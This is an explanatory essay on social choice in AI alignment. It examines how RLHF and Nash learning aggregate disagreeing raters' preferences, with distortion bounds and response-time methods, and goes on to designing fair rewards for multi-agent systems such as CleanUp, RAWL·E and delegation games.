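$$P(\text{A beats B})=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

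This is the noisy-choice formula from inverse reinforcement learning, applied to two options. If 60% of raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the original model gives answer y with probability π₀(y), the ideal result is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}$$

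where η is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often. With η = 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, the same as A's share of the vote. With η = 10, it gives A 98% of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, add that many developers replace split votes with the majority's choice before they fit the reward, so that 60–40 counts as 100–0.

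All this assumes that everyone's choices reflect the same set of scores, so the formula treats disagreement between people as noise. Even one person's choices can leave that person's reward undetermined.

### What the fitted reward measures

When people disagree, the fitted reward ranks answers by their *Borda score*, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda score is its average chance of beating a randomly chosen alternative. To see why, suppose the developers have unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score they like. At the best fit, a small change to any one score can't improve the predictions. For every answer y, this requires

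$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y\text{ beats }z)\big]$$

where z is a random alternative. The right side is y's Borda score. The left side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Suppose 100 people have the following utilities for three answers, and always choose the one they prefer.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
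| 60 people | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 40 people | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average utility | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Borda score | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

B gets the highest reward because it always beats C, although A has more than twice B's average utility. If raters never saw C, A would win 60% of its comparisons and get the higher reward. Adding C can't change how A and B rank by total utility, because their totals don't depend on whether anyone writes C.

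In this case the Borda score picks B, the minority's favourite, because B is nobody's last choice. But the result depends on which answers are compared, and language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to near-duplicates. They also point out that a real reward model's scores can't be set independently, because the same parameters determine all of them. The model can therefore rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first.

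### Identical votes, different totals

With only two answers, the Borda score is just the share of the vote, and the basic problem is easier to see.

| | 60 people | 40 people | Votes for A | Total for A minus total for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal strength | Prefer A by 1 | Prefer B by 1 | 60% | +20 |
| Strong minority | Prefer A by 1 | Prefer B by 3 | 60% | −60 |

A has the larger total in the first row and B in the second, but the votes are the same in both. Asking more people wouldn't help, because each vote records only which option someone favours, not how strongly.

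The example assumes that people never choose the answer they like less. If they sometimes do, their mistakes give some information about how much they care, because people who care more make fewer mistakes. Suppose each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities. A then gets 55% of the votes in the first row and 46% in the second, so the majority vote is right both times. But someone who prefers B by 3 already chooses it 95% of the time, so a preference twice as strong could add very few votes. Halpern and colleagues note that unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with the difference in utility, two populations can produce the same votes but have different total utilities.

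### How much utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average that a method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the utility they might have had. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses x over y with probability

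$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[u(x)-u(y)]\big)$$

The higher β is, the more reliably people pick the answer they prefer.

If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

For large β this is about β/2. More reliable choices lead to a larger loss because if a person never makes mistakes, her choices don't show how much she cares.

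Suppose that β = 5 and about 20% of people have a utility of 1 for a special answer and 0 for all the others. The other 80% have a utility of 0 for the special answer and 0.1 for each of the others. When people compare the special answer with another one, the minority almost always chooses it and the majority chooses it about 38% of the time, so it wins about half the comparisons. Every other pair also splits evenly, because everyone is indifferent between the two answers. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but the votes don't distinguish it from them. With many answers, any method based on these votes will probably miss it and choose an answer with an average utility about 2.5 times lower. In effect, weak preferences shift about 2.5 times as many votes per unit of utility as strong ones.

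A method called *Nash learning from human feedback* attains this bound. It skips the reward and looks for a policy, a probability for each answer, that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. Such a policy always exists, even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Gölz and colleagues' proof is short. Let L = ¼ and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. Because of the curve's shape, for any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

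$$\sigma(\beta(u-v))-\tfrac12\ \le\ \beta(Lu-\ell v)$$

The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility, W\*. Averaging the inequality over people and answers therefore gives LW ≥ ℓW\*, where W is the Nash policy's average utility. So the distortion W\*/W is at most L/ℓ, which equals the lower bound.

The Borda rule does somewhat worse. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is at most the square of the lower bound. Alipour and Goyal (*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, 2026) proved that the distortion is also at most twice the lower bound when each answer faces all the others equally often. The last column below gives the smaller of these two upper bounds.

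| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower bound, which Nash learning attains | Borda's distortion is at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

These are worst cases, and a typical population may lose much less. The guarantee for Nash learning applies only to the average. If people split 60–40 between two answers and nothing limits how far the model can change, Nash learning gives the majority's answer every time.

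### When standard training does well

The figures for Borda apply to RLHF only if there is no limit on how far the trained model can move from the original. Gölz and colleagues prove that with such a limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. If developers choose the two answers in a comparison together instead of independently, the distortion can be unbounded even when β is fixed. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis.

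The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers the model gives. Here is a smaller version of their example, again with β = 5.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Chance of beating C | 3.2% | 3.6% | – |

Suppose C appears in nearly all the comparisons, but the original model almost never produces it. The fitted reward ranks B above A because raters prefer B to C slightly more often than they prefer A to C. The limit on how far training can move the model from the original keeps C rare, so the main effect of training is to favour B over A. A has more than six times B's average utility and would beat B in 71% of direct comparisons, but raters hardly ever compare the two directly.

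In 2026 Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, argued that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner" after all. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, and their results are consistent. Gölz and colleagues let the comparisons come from any source and left open what happens when they come from the original model. Oko and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion then grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate apart from a constant factor. In the example, raters would then mostly compare A with B, and A would get the higher reward. When the comparisons come from a different source, the distortion in a representative case grows roughly as β times a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that source and the original model give an answer. Oko and colleagues describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

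The analysis also uses a slightly modified algorithm, which *clips* the rewards (cuts off extreme values) before training the language model. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, 2026) add that the result assumes a β of at least 1, unlimited comparisons and two answers drawn independently from the original model.

So developers have a good reason to collect comparisons of their own model's answers instead of reusing comparisons of another model's. But "decent" still allows a large loss when small differences in utility strongly affect people's choices, and in the 20% example, comparisons would not reveal the special answer whichever answers people compared.

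### Finding out how strongly people feel

A more egalitarian rule depends on how utility is spread across people as well as on its average. Suppose answers differ only in detail and humour, and consider two populations.

| | A detailed answer | A funny answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divided over detail | +1 for half, −1 for half | 0 for everyone |
| Divided over humour | 0 for everyone | +1 for half, −1 for half |

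Every average is zero, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Someone who cares about the worst off would choose the funny answer for the people divided over detail, and the detailed answer for those divided over humour. We can't tell which population we have from one comparison per person, because every possible comparison splits both populations evenly.

Two comparisons per person can show whether people disagree about detail or about humour. We ask each person to compare a plain answer with one that is much more detailed and slightly funnier, and with one that is much more detailed and slightly more serious. If people disagree about detail, each person will choose the plain answer either both times or never, whereas if they disagree about humour, each will choose it exactly once.

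Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences if three conditions hold. Each person's utility must be a weighted sum of known features of the answer, each person's vector of weights, θ, must have length 1, and the developer must be able to construct pairs of answers whose features differ in any direction. One comparison is enough if people can also say whether their preference is strong.

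Ge and colleagues also prove that one ordinary comparison each is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, which seems to contradict the 60–40 example. The difference lies in the assumption about length. If q is a random direction in which two answers differ, and sign(θ·q) is +1 or −1 depending on which answer the person chooses, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\operatorname{sign}(\theta\cdot q)\,q\big]=c\,\frac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

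for some constant c. Averaging over people therefore gives the average of their preferences after scaling each person's to length 1. Someone who cares three times as much about everything counts the same as anyone else. As with stretching everyone's scale from 0 to 1, the method assumes an exchange rate between people instead of finding one.

Asking each person for two comparisons helps only if developers record which comparisons came from the same person. In the 20% example, about 31% of people who see the special answer in two separate comparisons choose it both times, if their errors are independent, compared with 25% for any other answer. This difference would reveal the special answer, but Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound still applies to Borda and Nash learning, which ignore such patterns. Asking people to pick the best of three answers gives similar information in a single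 question, because they have preferred their choice to both of the others. Halpern and colleagues report a 2026 result that, under suitable conditions, best-of-three choices reveal essentially everything about the distribution of preferences.

Response times can add information without extra questions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a psychological model in which a person's impression of two answers wanders randomly but drifts towards the one she prefers. The speed of the drift, d, is the difference in utility between the answers, and she decides when the impression reaches a threshold, b. Her average decision time is (b/d) tanh(bd). If b is 1, people with a utility difference of 3 take 0.33 units of time on average, and people with a difference of 1 take 0.76, so the minority with the stronger preference in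 the 60–40 example would answer more than twice as fast as the majority.

Echenique and colleagues use each person's choice and response time to estimate the difference in utility between the options for that person. Each estimate is very noisy, but the average approaches the population's true average as more estimates are included, even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. They tested the method on simulated data and on real choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. It did as well as a version that was given the threshold, while a method that used only the choices had an error that more data didn't remove.

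The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If Ann is more cautious than Ben, she will take longer to decide and seem to care less. This is another assumption about how to compare people, but psychologists can at least partly test it. Raters also have to read long answers before choosing, and differences in reading speed could easily hide differences in decision time. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but the usual datasets for training language models don't yet include response times.

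### Whose preferences a shared policy serves

A minority with strong preferences can lose in two ways, and better measurement helps only with the first. First, votes may not show how much its members care, as in the 60–40 example. Second, even if the developers measure this perfectly, the majority's gains may add up to more. If 10 people prefer B by 3 and 90 prefer A by 1, A has the larger total, 90 against 30.

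Brodkey and colleagues tested how a shared policy affects different groups, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person, in which the higher-rated coffee always won. They then used Nash learning to find a single set of probabilities for serving the coffees to everyone, and compared it with a policy that could treat groups differently. The six overlapping groups included everyone and groups based on age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. In this experiment, a group's distortion compares its utility with what it would get from the best fixed set of probabilities for that group. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-served group.

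| Policy | Coffee | Answers to a question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One policy for everyone (Nash learning) | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Different policies for different groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The shared policy, which was meant to learn what people like, raised average utility compared with serving coffees at random, but lowered it for several groups. The worst-served group did better under random service. The last column comes from a similar test in which a language model simulated 16 kinds of people and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Serving answers at random did badly in that test, partly because two of the six were wrong.

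The experiment tested Nash learning instead of a fitted reward, so it is only indirect evidence about RLHF. The researchers chose some groups because their preferences differed from the average, which makes the gap larger than it would be for randomly chosen groups. Treating ratings as utilities also assumes that people use the rating scale in the same way. Still, the experiment shows with real preferences that a policy can raise the average while making some groups worse off.

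Brodkey and colleagues also prove that their method can match the best possible guarantee for every listed group at once, even when people belong to several groups. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer and the limit on change allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1. But developers have to know who belongs to which group, and an unlisted group gets no guarantee of its own.

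Separate policies also don't help when one decision affects everybody, such as who gets a donated kidney. For such cases, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose maximising total utility with a limit on how much any person or group may lose. The strictest possible limit protects the worst-off person first, as maximin does. The proposal seems a reasonable compromise, but someone still has to choose the limit, and developers can apply it only after estimating each person's or group's utilities separately.

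People who know that strong preferences count for more also have a reason to exaggerate, as Ben did when he claimed to be ill. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe ways of combining preferences that give nobody a reason to lie. One is a vote on each question that counts only which side people are on, so it again hides how much the minority cares. Response times might be harder to fake, but only until raters learned that quick answers counted for more.

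## Defining reward for several agents

Developers who train one model on many people's judgments need only one reward. When several agents act at the same time, developers also have to decide which reward each agent receives.

Suppose Ann and Ben each own a robot that works in a shared orchard, where apples grow only if somebody keeps the irrigation channel clear. In each round, a robot can pick apples or clear the channel. If one clears while the other picks, the picker gets 10 apples for its owner. If both pick, the trees dry out and each robot gets 2. If both clear, neither gets anything.

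The designer has to decide whose welfare counts. Ann's and Ben's presumably does, and that of neighbours who use the same water might too. The designer also needs an observable measure of welfare, such as apples delivered. If she counts apples, she treats an apple as worth the same to Ann as to Ben. She then has to choose how to combine the two totals, and whether to reward each robot for its own apples, the group's result or a mixture.

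If each robot's reward is its own apples, picking pays more than clearing whatever the other robot does, so both pick. If both robots receive the sum, it pays for one to clear while the other picks. But the sum is the same whichever robot does the picking. Suppose that swapping jobs costs one round of picking, because the robots have to cross the orchard. Over ten rounds, the designer could get these results:

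| Plan | Ann's apples | Ben's apples | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both always pick | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Fixed roles | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Swap once, halfway | 50 | 40 | 90 |

Fixed roles give the larger sum but leave Ben with nothing, so Nash welfare and maximin favour swapping. If Ann owned both robots, though, she would get all 100 apples from fixed roles, and the gap between the robots' scores would harm nobody. Inequality between agents' rewards matters only if the rewards represent how well somebody's life is going.

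### When agents act for people

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, distinguish agents' rewards from people's welfare. Each person delegates her decisions to one agent, and every outcome gives each agent a reward and each person a separate payoff. An agent may fail to pursue what its person wants, which is a problem of control. Agents may also serve their own people well but work badly together, which is a problem of cooperation. In one example, two self-driving cars each get 6 for taking the motorway or 2 for taking the coast road. If both choose the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast road. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. Their total is 6, but it would have been 8 if they had taken different roads.

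Even agents with neither kind of problem can fail to maximise total utility for the people they serve. Suppose Ann's and Ben's agents have to agree on a meeting time.

| Time | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Reward of Ann's agent | Reward of Ben's agent | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morning | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noon | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
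| Afternoon | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each agent ranks the times, and all gambles between them, exactly as its person does. But a unit of reward represents 10 units of welfare for Ann and only 4 for Ben. The agents therefore maximise their total reward by choosing noon, although the morning produces more welfare.

Sourbut and colleagues describe this mismatch with a ratio for each person,

$$r_i=\frac{\hat m_i}{m_i}$$

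where $\hat m_i$ measures how much the person's payoff varies across outcomes and $m_i$ measures the same for the agent's reward. Here the ratios are 10 and 4. Suppose the agents are fully capable, cooperate perfectly and share their people's preferences. They then always reach an outcome that can't be improved for one person without hurting another. They are sure to reach the largest total only if the ratio is the same for everyone. A designer who stretches every agent's reward to run from 0 to 1, as in the table, has therefore chosen an exchange rate between the people, perhaps without noticing.

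She can't use the ratios to work out which rate is right, because she must already have Ann's and Ben's welfare on a common scale to calculate them. When Sourbut and colleagues test how well an observer could estimate their measures from data, they assume that the data include everyone's payoffs.

### Unequal roles in CleanUp

The orchard is a small version of CleanUp, a game that researchers often use to study cooperation between learning agents. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, trained seven agents to play it. An agent gets a reward for each apple it picks, but apples stop growing if the river becomes too polluted, and an agent can't pick apples while it cleans the river. One group of agents learned to maximise the sum of everyone's expected returns, and the other learned to maximise *proportional fairness*, the logarithmic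 form of the Nash welfare of those returns. Both groups used the same learning algorithm, and each agent had its own neural networks.

The fair group ended up picking about 120 apples per episode, in roughly equal shares. The group trained on the sum levelled off near 40 apples. Only two of its agents picked apples, and the other five cleaned or did nothing. Its Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one agent has everything, was near 0.8.

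The agents trained on the sum achieved a smaller sum than the fair group (40 against 120), so a perfect sum-maximiser would have preferred the fair group's behaviour. The result therefore doesn't show that the largest sum requires such unequal roles. Xu and colleagues suggest that the shared reward made learning difficult, because an agent received credit for other agents' apples whatever it did itself. They also acknowledge that apples grew back too quickly for seven agents to create much scarcity, so agents seldom had to choose between a large total and equal shares.

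A follow-up, *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. In it, the agents trained on the sum used stronger algorithms, and the new fair agents collected only minimally more apples in total on CleanUp, though they still tended to share them more equally. Much of the threefold gap in the first study therefore probably came from the training method. The orchard example shows that a sum can favour unequal roles, but CleanUp is weak evidence of how often this happens.

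#### How much each agent should care about the others

The first study also varied how much weight each agent gave to the others. If $V_i$ is agent i's expected return, the agent maximised

$$\ln V_i+\kappa\sum_{j\ne i}\ln V_j$$

At κ = 0 an agent cares only about itself, and at κ = 1 all agents have the same objective. With the main algorithm, κ = 0.7 produced the most apples. Full sharing (κ = 1) did worst on both apples and equality, which fits the explanation that shared credit makes learning harder. At κ = 0.2, agents were less willing to clean and the total also fell.

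For two players in a prisoner's dilemma, we can calculate how much concern is enough. Suppose each gets 4 if both cooperate, while someone who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 1. Cooperation is stable if

$$\kappa\ge\frac{\ln5-\ln4}{\ln4-\ln1}\approx0.16$$

With plain payoffs instead of logarithms, the threshold is (5 − 4)/(4 − 1), or about 0.33. Logarithms lower the threshold because they make the victim's fall from 4 to 1 count for more. But this advantage depends on where zero is on the payoff scale. If we add 10 to every payoff, the threshold with logarithms rises to 0.29.

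### A reward for helping the worst off

In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) put concern for the worst off into each agent's reward. In their RAWL·E system, four agents forage on a grid that starts with 12 berries. They can move, eat a berry or throw one to another agent, and they lose health at every step. In one scenario, tall agents can find berries only in trees and short agents only on the ground. In the other, each agent can pick only in its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others.

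An agent's well-being is the time it could survive on its health and the berries it carries. After each action, a RAWL·E agent compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after. It receives 0.4 if this minimum rose and loses 0.4 if it fell. (Elsewhere the paper instead describes the −0.4 as a penalty for passing up a chance to raise the minimum.) Agents in the comparison group don't receive this adjustment. They earn 1 for finding a berry and 1 for eating it, while RAWL·E agents earn 0.8 for each, so that the adjustment doesn't simply give RAWL·E agents more reward overall. Both kinds earn 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent and 1 for surviving the episode, and lose 1 if they die.

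The table gives averages over 2,000 test episodes of up to 50 steps.

| | Trees and ground: comparison | Trees and ground: RAWL·E | Allotments: comparison | Allotments: RAWL·E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Gini coefficient of well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
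| Total berries eaten | 16.52 | 16.96 | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Steps before the episode ended | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

RAWL·E agents threw berries more often, for example when they were healthy and a neighbour was badly off. The lowest well-being was higher by about a third in the first scenario and by half in the second. The differences in berries eaten, both by the worst-off agent and in total, weren't statistically significant, and the gain in survival was very small.

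These results show that a small reward for raising the minimum can make agents share. They don't show that maximin does better than the sum, because agents in the comparison group each maximise their own reward and nobody maximises total well-being. Every agent also observes everyone else's well-being exactly, in the same units, so the problem of measuring and comparing welfare doesn't arise. The absolute figures also need care because they don't fit the published settings. An agent that starts with a health of 5 and loses 0.01 per step would survive 500 steps without eating, yet some episodes ended before step 50, which happens only if all four agents die.

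The design also has a loophole, because the adjustment depends only on whether the minimum rises or falls, not on how far. Suppose the lowest well-being drops from 10 to 7 in one step, then rises back to 10 in three steps of 1. An agent responsible for all four changes loses 0.4 once and gains it three times, so it ends up 0.8 ahead although nobody is better off than before. If the adjustment were proportional to the change in the minimum, the gains and losses would cancel out.

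### Training agents on a fairness score

A designer can instead train the whole group on one score, such as an α-fair function of the agents' expected returns. The follow-up to the CleanUp study explains how. The agents play some episodes, and a separate network for each agent estimates its expected return, $V_i$. The same network helps to estimate each action's *advantage*, $A_i$, which is how much better the action is for agent i than what the agents would usually do. The advantages are then combined as

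$$A_F=\sum_i\frac{A_i}{(\nu+V_i)^{\alpha}}$$

and training makes an action more likely if $A_F$ is positive. The constant ν keeps the bottom of the fraction above zero.

Suppose an action would raise Ann's agent's return by 3 and lower Ben's agent's by 1, when their expected returns are 40 and 10. With α = 0, the combined advantage is +2, so the action becomes more likely. With α = 1 and ν close to zero, it is 3/40 − 1/10 = −0.025, so the action becomes less likely. If ν is 10 instead, it is 3/50 − 1/20 = +0.01, so the action becomes more likely. The choice of ν, which can look like a technical detail, therefore affects how much priority the worse-off agent gets.

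Xu and colleagues have the agents update their behaviour one at a time, each taking account of the updates before it. They prove that, in an idealised version, no round of training lowers the score. The agents approach behaviour that none of them could improve on by changing alone, though several might still do better by changing together. The proof requires positive rewards and agents that can see the whole state of the game. In practice, training became less stable when α was above 1. The score then depends mostly on the worst-off agent, so if that agent stops learning, the whole group learns from a poor signal.

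A generalised Gini function weights the advantages by rank instead. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the same action scores 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = +1/3, so it becomes more likely. Ben's agent would have to lose more than 1.5 for the score to turn negative.

Retraining a system each time its owners change their view of fairness can be expensive. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, leave the original policy unchanged and multiply its probability of each action by a score from a second network, which estimates the action's effect on the Gini function. The second network also needs a record of what each person has already received, because the best action can depend on it. Suppose the choice is between 3 units for Ann and 2 for Ben. If Ann already has 10 and Ben has 4, helping Ben gives the higher Gini score, 7.33 against 7. If their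 totals are swapped, helping Ann gives the higher score, 8 against 6.67.

### Fair in each episode or fair on average

A designer can score each episode and average the scores, or average each agent's returns and score the averages. The results can be very different. For example, if two agents take turns getting all of a fixed reward, every episode is unequal but their average returns are equal.

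| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum | Lower return | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odd episodes | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Even episodes | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average returns | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 25 |

By maximin or Nash welfare, every episode scores zero, but the average returns score 5 or 25. The sum is 10 either way. More generally, for any concave score W, such as maximin, a generalised Gini function or an α-fair sum, and returns R that vary between episodes,

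$$\mathbb{E}[W(R)]\le W(\mathbb{E}[R])$$

so a designer who switches from the first method to the second can make a system look fairer without changing it.

Siddique and colleagues argue that only a score of expected returns properly guarantees fair treatment. Their argument is reasonable when the same people go through many short episodes, because they care about what they receive over time. It is much less convincing when an episode lasts for years or when each episode involves new people.

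A theorem in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) shows that judging a policy's fairness by expected returns may require little more than maximising their average. The paper considers a platform that coordinates many participants, such as a taxi company that sets prices and sends drivers around New York. The fairness measure covers the drivers but not the passengers, whose interests count only as far as the platform's own performance reflects them. If the participants are interchangeable, the designer can take any policy and assign its roles at random. Everyone then has the same expected return, equal to the old average. No fairness measure in the large class the paper considers ranks this below the original policy, so a policy with the highest average return is also the fairest, provided it treats everyone alike.

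In the orchard, the designer could toss a coin once to decide whose robot picks for all ten rounds. Ann and Ben would each expect 50 apples. If the robots instead swapped halfway, with a coin toss for who picks first, each owner would expect only 45. The single toss therefore scores higher on expected returns, although one owner is certain to get nothing. Somebody had to go without in Diamond's hospital case, but here the designer can give both owners a reasonable share by giving up 10 apples in total, so equal chances are harder to accept as a substitute. She would do better to score what each owner receives over a whole season than to average over seasons in which only one of them gets any apples.

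### Equal say instead of equal outcomes

All these scores measure a system's performance by what people get. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) instead proposes giving everyone equal influence. In its setting, a system repeatedly picks one option for the whole group, and each option's average reward differs between agents. The system's policy sets the probability of picking each option. With N agents, each controls 1/N of the total probability, which must go to that agent's favourite option or options.

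Suppose two of three agents get a reward of 1 from option A and 0 from option B, while the third gets 0 from A and 1 from B. Giving the agents equal say means choosing A two-thirds of the time, maximising the sum of their rewards means always choosing A, and equalising their outcomes means choosing each option half the time, so no policy can do all three.

Caiata and colleagues compared policies in 7,776 artificial cases. Each score in the table has a maximum of 1.

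| What the policy aims for | Equal say | Equal outcomes | Total utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal say | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Largest sum | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Nash welfare | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Maximin | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Equal outcomes | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Equal say seems to reduce total utility very little here, while the other policies often deny people influence. In a test with 50 real voters' rankings of four candidates, equal say achieved 90% of the largest possible total, and the policy with the largest total scored only 0.38 for equal say. But the researchers gave every voter the same set of rewards for their first to fourth choices, so nobody could have unusually strong preferences. The score for equal outcomes is also lenient, because it squares the gaps between people's utilities. If two people could have equal utilities, a policy that gives them 0.8 and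 0.5 still scores 0.91.

The loss can be much larger in particular cases. In one of Caiata and colleagues' own examples, option A gives Ann 1 and Ben 0, while option B gives Ann 0.99 and Ben 1. Equal say requires choosing A half the time. Compared with always choosing B, Ann gains 0.005 and Ben loses 0.5. Equal say can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose Ann and Ben each get 1 from their own favourite option and 0 from the other's, and a third option would give each of them 0.9. Under equal say the system never chooses the third option, so they each average 0.5.

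Caiata and colleagues accept this kind of loss because they think representation is valuable in itself. People care about being heard, and the researchers cite a woman who left court angry after the judge dismissed her traffic ticket without listening to her evidence. But she wanted someone to consider her argument, which doesn't require a fixed share of the decisions. If Ann and Ben would both rather have the third option, it is hard to see how refusing it respects their views. A better version of the rule would let them agree to pool their shares.

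### Agents that report their own values

When the system has to ask people what they want, equal say gives them less reason to misstate their preferences than the sum does. If Ann has a single favourite option, her share goes to it however strongly she says she feels, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. Naming another option would only move her share to something she likes less.

A system that adds up reported values gives people a reason to exaggerate. In *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) describe a central allocator that assigns resources such as taxi rides. Each agent sends the allocator its estimate of the long-run value of each of its options. If fairness were ignored, the allocator would choose the assignment with the highest total estimated value. Their method adjusts the estimates to favour agents who have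 received little so far, and discourages well-off agents from taking resources that others could use. It doesn't require retraining the agents, and the researchers tested it on ride-sharing, homelessness prevention and job allocation.

Suppose a ride is worth 6 to one driver and 8 to another, and both have earned the same so far. If the first driver's agent reports 10 and the allocator accepts the report, the ride will go to the wrong driver. The fairness adjustment doesn't prevent this, because it uses the same reported values. The allocator could compare each agent's claims with its later earnings, and give less weight to its reports if it regularly claims 10 and earns 6. This works for fares, which the company can observe, but not for a hidden need, such as a driver's debts or illness. For those, the allocator would have to make each claim count against the agent later, as the planner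 did with food.

This problem can't arise in CleanUp and RAWL·E, because the program supplies everyone's reward or well-being directly. Good results in those games are therefore weak evidence of how the same objectives would work among people who can hide or misstate their needs.

### Checks a designer can run

Before the system affects anyone, a designer can test how far her results depend on her initial choices.

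The designer can begin by rescaling one agent's reward. In the meeting example, the agents still choose noon if she multiplies the reward of Ann's agent by any number between about 0.42 and 1.87. Above that range they choose the morning, and below it the afternoon. She doesn't need to know the exact exchange rate if she is confident it lies within the range. Multiplying an agent's reward makes no difference to Nash welfare's choice, so for Nash welfare she should add a constant to the reward instead.

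She should also report what every agent receives, along with the total and a measure of inequality. Suppose four agents get 0, 10, 10 and 10 under one policy and 5, 5, 5 and 15 under another. Both policies have a total of 30 and a Gini coefficient of 0.25, but only the first leaves an agent with nothing. If the agents start in different places, she should check whether agents from the same starting places always do badly. She should report these figures for single episodes as well as on average, since averages hide turn-taking and luck.

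Running the system for longer can change which policy looks best. In the orchard, swapping roles once loses 10% of the apples over ten rounds but only 1% over a hundred, which leaves Ann with 500 and Ben with 490. A longer run can also reveal the slow divergence between people that a short-sighted policy causes. The CleanUp episodes lasted 100 steps and the RAWL·E episodes at most 50, so neither study could have detected an effect that takes several hundred steps to appear.

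Finally, she can replace her measure of welfare with another plausible one. The RAWL·E results allow this comparison. In the allotments, the worst-off agent does 51% better if we measure well-being by how long it could survive, but only 19% better if we count the berries it ate, and the second difference isn't statistically significant. If a conclusion holds for one measure and not the other, the designer has to find out, by some means other than more training runs, which measure is closer to the welfare of the people she wants to serve.
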